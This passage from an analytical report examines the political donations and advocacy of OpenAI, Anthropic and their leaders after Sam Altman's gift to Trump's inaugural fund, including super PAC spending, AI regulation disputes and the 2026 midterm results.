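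So fewer than one in five of the companies that benefited were known to have given to either project. Donors may still have done better than other companies. To find out, one would need to compare the share of donors' pending cases that continued with the share for companies that gave nothing. Claypool cautions that the tracker is incomplete and that a different administration would not necessarily have pursued every case.

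Policy changes could explain much of the pattern. Nearly half of the 47 technology cases in Public Citizen's earlier count involved cryptocurrency, an industry Trump had promised to support. Ripple, one of the inaugural fund's largest donors, ended up with a $125 million penalty after Biden's SEC had sought $1.95 billion. But the SEC also dropped its investigations of Immutable Labs and Horizen Labs, for which Public Citizen lists no ties to Trump. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau froze all its investigations in February 2025, whether or not the companies had donated.

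Individual donors had mixed results. The Justice Department reportedly closed investigations of the meatpacking industry that involved the parent company of Pilgrim's Pride, the inaugural fund's largest donor, but the administration later called for new ones. One federal investigation of Meta ended, but the FTC took its antitrust case against the company to trial even though Zuckerberg had reportedly lobbied for a settlement. Uber and its chief executive each gave $1 million, but the FTC sued the company on April 21, 2025, the day after the inaugural committee filed its list of donors.

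## What did the gift show about the politics of the leading AI companies?

Commentators disagree about what Altman's gift showed about the AI industry's politics. Some see it as a routine attempt to win favor with whoever holds power. Others see it as the start of a turn by AI companies toward Trump and lighter regulation, and still others think one man's gift is weak evidence about a company or an industry. The political activity of OpenAI, Anthropic and their leaders over the next two years gives some basis for choosing among these readings.

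### Three readings

The Associated Press story treated the gift as courtship, placing Altman among technology companies and executives "working to improve their relationships" with the new administration. Altman's earlier gifts to Biden and his 2025 fundraiser for Senator Warner fit this view. The industry was still hedging in October 2026, when *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* (Gold, 2026) described AI leaders who enjoyed a warm welcome at the White House while bracing for a Democratic Congress.

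Those who see a turn toward Trump reply that technology companies had never courted a president on this scale. Nover, in *AI companies splash the cash around for Trump's inauguration fund*, wrote that they had given to earlier inaugurations but never so unanimously. He said they wanted federal contracts and, above all, to avoid strict regulation. Lutz (2025), in *Sam Altman slams Democratic Party, declares himself 'politically homeless'*, described Altman's later break with the Democrats as part of a wider realignment in Silicon Valley. Nover also contrasted the 2025 gifts with 2021, when Biden reportedly did not accept donations from technology companies. That contrast is weak, because the companies might have been willing to give if Biden had let them, and he did accept money from Qualcomm. The later gifts are better evidence of a turn, since they were far larger and went into elections.

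One reason to treat the gift as one person's act is that Altman paid, not OpenAI. The leading AI companies also behaved differently, with Anthropic giving only $50,000. The sum was trivial for Altman, about 0.03% of the $3.4 billion fortune that Forbes estimated he had in July 2026, according to a Revolving Door Project profile. An outsider can infer little about Altman's convictions from a gift that small, and even less about his colleagues' convictions.

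### OpenAI's leaders after the inauguration

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, gave much more than Altman. Bloomberg Government's *Schwarzman, OpenAI's Brockman Boost $102 Million Trump War Chest* (2026) reported that he gave $25 million to the super PAC MAGA Inc. in the second half of 2025, about a quarter of what it raised in that period. According to Gizmodo, half of that money came from his wife, Anna, and each of them also gave $12.5 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC concerned with AI policy. The couple gave the two super PACs a total of $50 million, fifty times what Altman gave to the inauguration.

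The MAGA Inc. money is the best evidence for a turn toward Trump, because the super PAC exists to support him and has no particular position on AI. Altman's company Tools for Humanity had already given it $5 million. Tech Policy Press noted that United Healthcare was the only other corporate donor to give the super PAC that much between the election and the inauguration.

Brockman explained his donation in a December 2025 post on X, quoted by Business Insider (2026). He wrote that the United States must work closely with builders, researchers and entrepreneurs so that AI develops responsibly at home and the country stays competitive. That is a reason to engage with Washington, but it doesn't explain giving the money to one president's super PAC.

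Some of OpenAI's customers objected. QuitGPT, a boycott campaign that began in early 2026, cited the donation and urged people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions. Its organizers said that more than 1.5 million people had taken part by early March, including people who had only signed a pledge or shared the message. Many joined after OpenAI made an agreement with the Defense Department in late February, so the donation may not have been their main reason.

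Leading the Future caused more trouble inside the company. Fortune (2025) reported that it launched in August 2025 with a promised $100 million and planned to support candidates of both parties in line with the views of David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI. By the end of June 2026 it had raised $75 million. The Brockmans gave a third of that, and Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave nearly all the rest, at $25 million each.

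On June 1, 2026, OpenAI tried to distance itself from the group. *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) stated that the company had given nothing to super PACs, candidates or campaigns, that the Brockmans had acted in a personal capacity, and that "no outside political group speaks for OpenAI." Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) nevertheless counts OpenAI and Altman among donors who together gave over $180 million to AI-linked super PACs and dark money groups. The accounts may be compatible, since dark money groups are not super PACs and do not disclose their donors.

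Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future* gave more direct reasons for doubt. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, had advised on setting up the super PAC. Nathan Leamer, who runs its sister nonprofit, Build American AI, wrote in a text message that four entities funded his project and that "OpenAI is just one of them." He later added that "the corporate funders all have a say." Leading the Future denied that it or its affiliates had ever received money from OpenAI, and OpenAI said Lehane was no longer involved. Leamer may have used the company's name to refer to its president's money, in which case even an insider did not distinguish between the two.

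The Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, accused OpenAI of lying about its part in creating the super PAC Leading the Future. Lehane's advice and Brockman's money establish a close connection, but neither proves that the company controlled how the super PAC spent its funds.

The Brockmans had been due to give another $25 million in early 2026. The New York Times reported on September 30 that they had not done so, and the Wall Street Journal published its own account. Brockman had told OpenAI's staff in a Slack message in June that he had "no plans to donate more at this time," according to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026), which draws on both reports. He wrote that he felt terrible that the super PAC "keeps reflecting on the company." He had said in May that he disagreed with some of its spending, but in the message he presented the problem as a distraction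 and did not reject the group's aims. In July some OpenAI employees said they would pool more than $200,000 for a rival super PAC, the Guardrails Alliance. That group credited pressure from inside and outside OpenAI for Brockman's reversal.

Unlike Brockman, Altman said in June 2026 that he would not fund the midterms and wanted money out of politics. He was giving up little, since his known gifts to candidates in that cycle were small, but his position is still evidence against the idea that the inaugural gift began a growing personal investment in Trump's party. In October he told Politico that the AI industry's political spending was clearly not working. ИноСМИ's *Полное отсутствие понимания* (2026) carried the interview in Russian. This objection was weaker than his June one because it concerned only the spending's results.

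### Anthropic's money and its quarrel with the Pentagon

OpenAI's rival Anthropic openly put company money into political advocacy. In February 2026 it gave $20 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit founded by former members of Congress Chris Stewart, a Republican, and Brad Carson, a Democrat. Anthropic (2026) said that it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while governments made AI policy, and that vast resources had gone to groups opposed to safeguards. It gave another $20 million in July.

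Transformer's *Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections* revealed that Anthropic had barred the use of the first gift in federal elections. Anthropic disclosed the restriction only when Transformer asked about the law that forbids government contractors from making political contributions. Before then, many news outlets had assumed that the gift would pay for campaign advertisements through three super PACs allied with the nonprofit, and this mistake probably helped Public First by making it look like a match for Leading the Future.

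The restriction may also matter less than it appears. A nonprofit of this kind may not make electoral work its primary activity, which is usually taken to mean that it must spend less than half its money on such work. A large gift for public education therefore lets it spend more of other donors' money on elections. Public First Action had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026), and Anthropic had supplied only a quarter of that.

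Anthropic's leaders and staff could give without the restriction. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, gave $1 million to the Public First super PAC in May, and five other employees gave more than $2 million, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026). The same story lists $5,000 from OpenAI, but that company says it gives nothing to super PACs, so the donor was more likely an OpenAI employee.

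In April Anthropic also set up AnthroPAC, a conventional political action committee that gives directly to candidates. Employees fund it voluntarily, and the law limits each to $5,000 a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026). By December 1 it had given candidates $198,250, according to Transformer's *AnthroPAC* (2026). The listed gifts total $104,000 to 43 Republicans and $94,250 to 38 Democrats. The committee also gave $15,000 to each of the four Democratic and Republican campaign committees for the House and Senate. This is an ordinary, small-scale corporate effort to win goodwill, and it shows no clear partisan preference.

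Balanced giving did not secure good relations with the administration. In February 2026 the Defense Department demanded the right to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department the same day. The department labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic challenged the label in court.

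Anthropic and the Pentagon had a real disagreement about contract terms, which is enough to explain their break. The episode is better evidence that OpenAI and Anthropic differed in what they would refuse a government than that Trump was rewarding donors.

### What each side wants from AI law

The main dispute is over who should regulate AI and how strictly. Leading the Future wants light regulation and one set of national rules that overrides state laws, an approach called preemption. In 2025, it and Build American AI ran a $10 million campaign for preemption. Its donors can argue that fifty sets of state rules would slow American developers down. Opponents answer that preemption without strong federal rules would leave AI almost unregulated, since Congress has not yet passed a general AI safety law.

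Public First opposes preemption unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards than the states have. It also wants risk-management disclosures from frontier labs, export controls on AI chips, and rules aimed at biological weapons and cyberattacks. By July Anthropic (2026) was going further, asking that governments be able to verify companies' safety claims, fine those that break the rules, and ultimately slow or block models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe. These measures would burden Anthropic too, but less than some of its competitors, because it already does much of this work.

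OpenAI moved closer to Anthropic's position during 2026. It had supported an Illinois bill to shield AI companies from liability, but it dropped its support after employees complained, and endorsed a much stronger bill, SB 315. It also suggested that SB 315, New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53 could set the standard for federal law. Build American AI endorsed SB 315 after it passed, and the super PAC Leading the Future came out in favor of the RAISE Act. A group backed by Andreessen Horowitz had opposed both. So by the summer, Leading the Future's two main funders no longer agreed on AI regulation.

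This is some evidence against the view that Altman's gift began a turn toward lighter regulation, at least for OpenAI. But the shift is limited, since a company can endorse state laws as a model and still hope that a federal version will stop states from going further. *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Altman acknowledged a remaining gap with Anthropic on regulation and argued that AI's benefits justify accepting some harm. *Sam Altman says the Trump AI accord is a start* (Stan, 2026) reports that a few days later he called the accord "much better than nothing" but said more would be needed.

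### How their candidates fared

The two networks' most expensive contest was the June 2026 Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, but Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

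After that, the networks became cautious. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that they had spent $50.7 million on primaries, and that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. Sledge linked this retreat to public anger over data centers and the threat to jobs. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats.

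Leading the Future lost the competitive race on which it spent the most. In South Carolina, the Democrat Annie Andrews, who had mocked Darline Graham as "Data Center Darline," won Graham's Senate seat. Stan puts the spending for Graham at $4.8 million, while *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) puts it at nearly $4.1 million. In North Carolina, Leading the Future helped the Republican Laurie Buckhout win her primary, but she then lost to the Democrat Don Davis. The Guardrails Alliance had supported Davis by attacking Buckhout.

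Public First had mixed results. It spent $600,000 against Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican who lost his seat, and backed Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska in his primary. Ricketts was re-elected. But it spent $960,000 to help Rhett Marques win a Republican primary in Alabama, and he lost in November. Public First called the elections "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts," overlooking its own defeats.

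White found that the side backed by AI and cryptocurrency groups had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the morning after the vote. The money on the losing side came to $74.7 million, but more than $64 million of that was cryptocurrency money in one Ohio race, so the total is weak evidence about AI. Fortune found that most Republicans backed by either AI network in the closest races lost. Much of that was because Republicans did badly overall, so the results were not a clear vote on AI law. Voters' rejection of data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures is more direct evidence of their views.

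The industry's later spending on candidates in safe seats suggests another purpose for the money. White describes a strategy of giving modest sums to near-certain winners, which can buy or reward loyalty and also makes a group's record look better. The recipient of an inaugural gift has already won, so in this respect Altman's $1 million is closer to that later spending than to Brockman's $25 million for MAGA Inc.

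### Can a leader's gift be separated from the company?

Altman's personal gift can be separated from OpenAI in law, but the separation is much harder to maintain in politics, because any official who knows of the gift also knows which company he runs and what it needs from Washington. OpenAI made the separation less convincing when its head of global affairs advised on a super PAC that Greg Brockman, the company's president, then funded. Brockman acknowledged to staff that the super PAC kept reflecting on the company.

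The separation between executives' personal donations and their company's position holds better for policy. OpenAI came to endorse state safety laws while its president, Greg Brockman, still had money in a group that had campaigned to override such laws. By the summer of 2026, his donations did not reflect OpenAI's position.

Amodei's gift raises the same problem, although it has drawn less criticism. Anthropic had promised that its money would not influence elections, and Amodei then gave $1 million of his own to a super PAC in the same network. If Brockman's gifts reflect on OpenAI, Amodei's gift reflects on Anthropic, especially because he and the company want similar laws.

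### Party or regulation?

The split between the two companies isn't clearly partisan, although it looks that way if one compares only Brockman's gift to MAGA Inc. with Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon. Leading the Future and Public First each run one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans, and AnthroPAC gave slightly more to Republicans. In New York, the two networks spent more than $20 million fighting over which Democrat should win.

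Regulatory aims explain these choices better. They explain why Anthropic's money went to a group with a Republican co-founder, and why OpenAI's safety-minded employees objected to a super PAC that supported candidates of both parties. But they describe the networks better than they describe the companies, now that OpenAI has moved away from Andreessen Horowitz. They also don't explain the gifts to Trump himself. A donor who cared only about the content of AI law would have little reason to give to MAGA Inc., unless he thought the president's goodwill was the surest way to get the law he wanted.

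### Should a lab court the government?

There is a good case that a frontier lab should work with whatever government is in office. Its staff often know more than officials about what the newest models can do, and the government decides on chip exports, power supply and military use whether or not it has good advice. A lab that talked only to politicians it liked would leave that advice to others and put its own political judgment above the voters'. On this view, $1 million for an inauguration is a legal courtesy to the office, and a cheap one if it helps officials take warnings about AI seriously.

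Critics reply that a lab can do all of this without paying. *The Great A.I. PAC Crackup* (Krietzberg, 2026) reports that Altman met White House officials and lawmakers of both parties in June 2026, the same month that he disavowed funding the midterms. The Campaign Legal Center argues that big money shapes which policies officials support, but officials can also gain influence over donors. A lab that has spent money to win a president's goodwill risks losing it when it objects to what he wants, for instance when his administration asks it to drop a limit on the use of its models. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon showed how much a lab can lose by objecting. It also showed that one lab's refusal may change little, since a competitor was ready to make an agreement at once.

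Nobody can know whether a larger inaugural gift would have made Anthropic more compliant, or a smaller one would have made OpenAI less so. But the duty to engage with government is a reason for labs to brief officials, testify and share test results, and they can do all of this without their leaders donating money.
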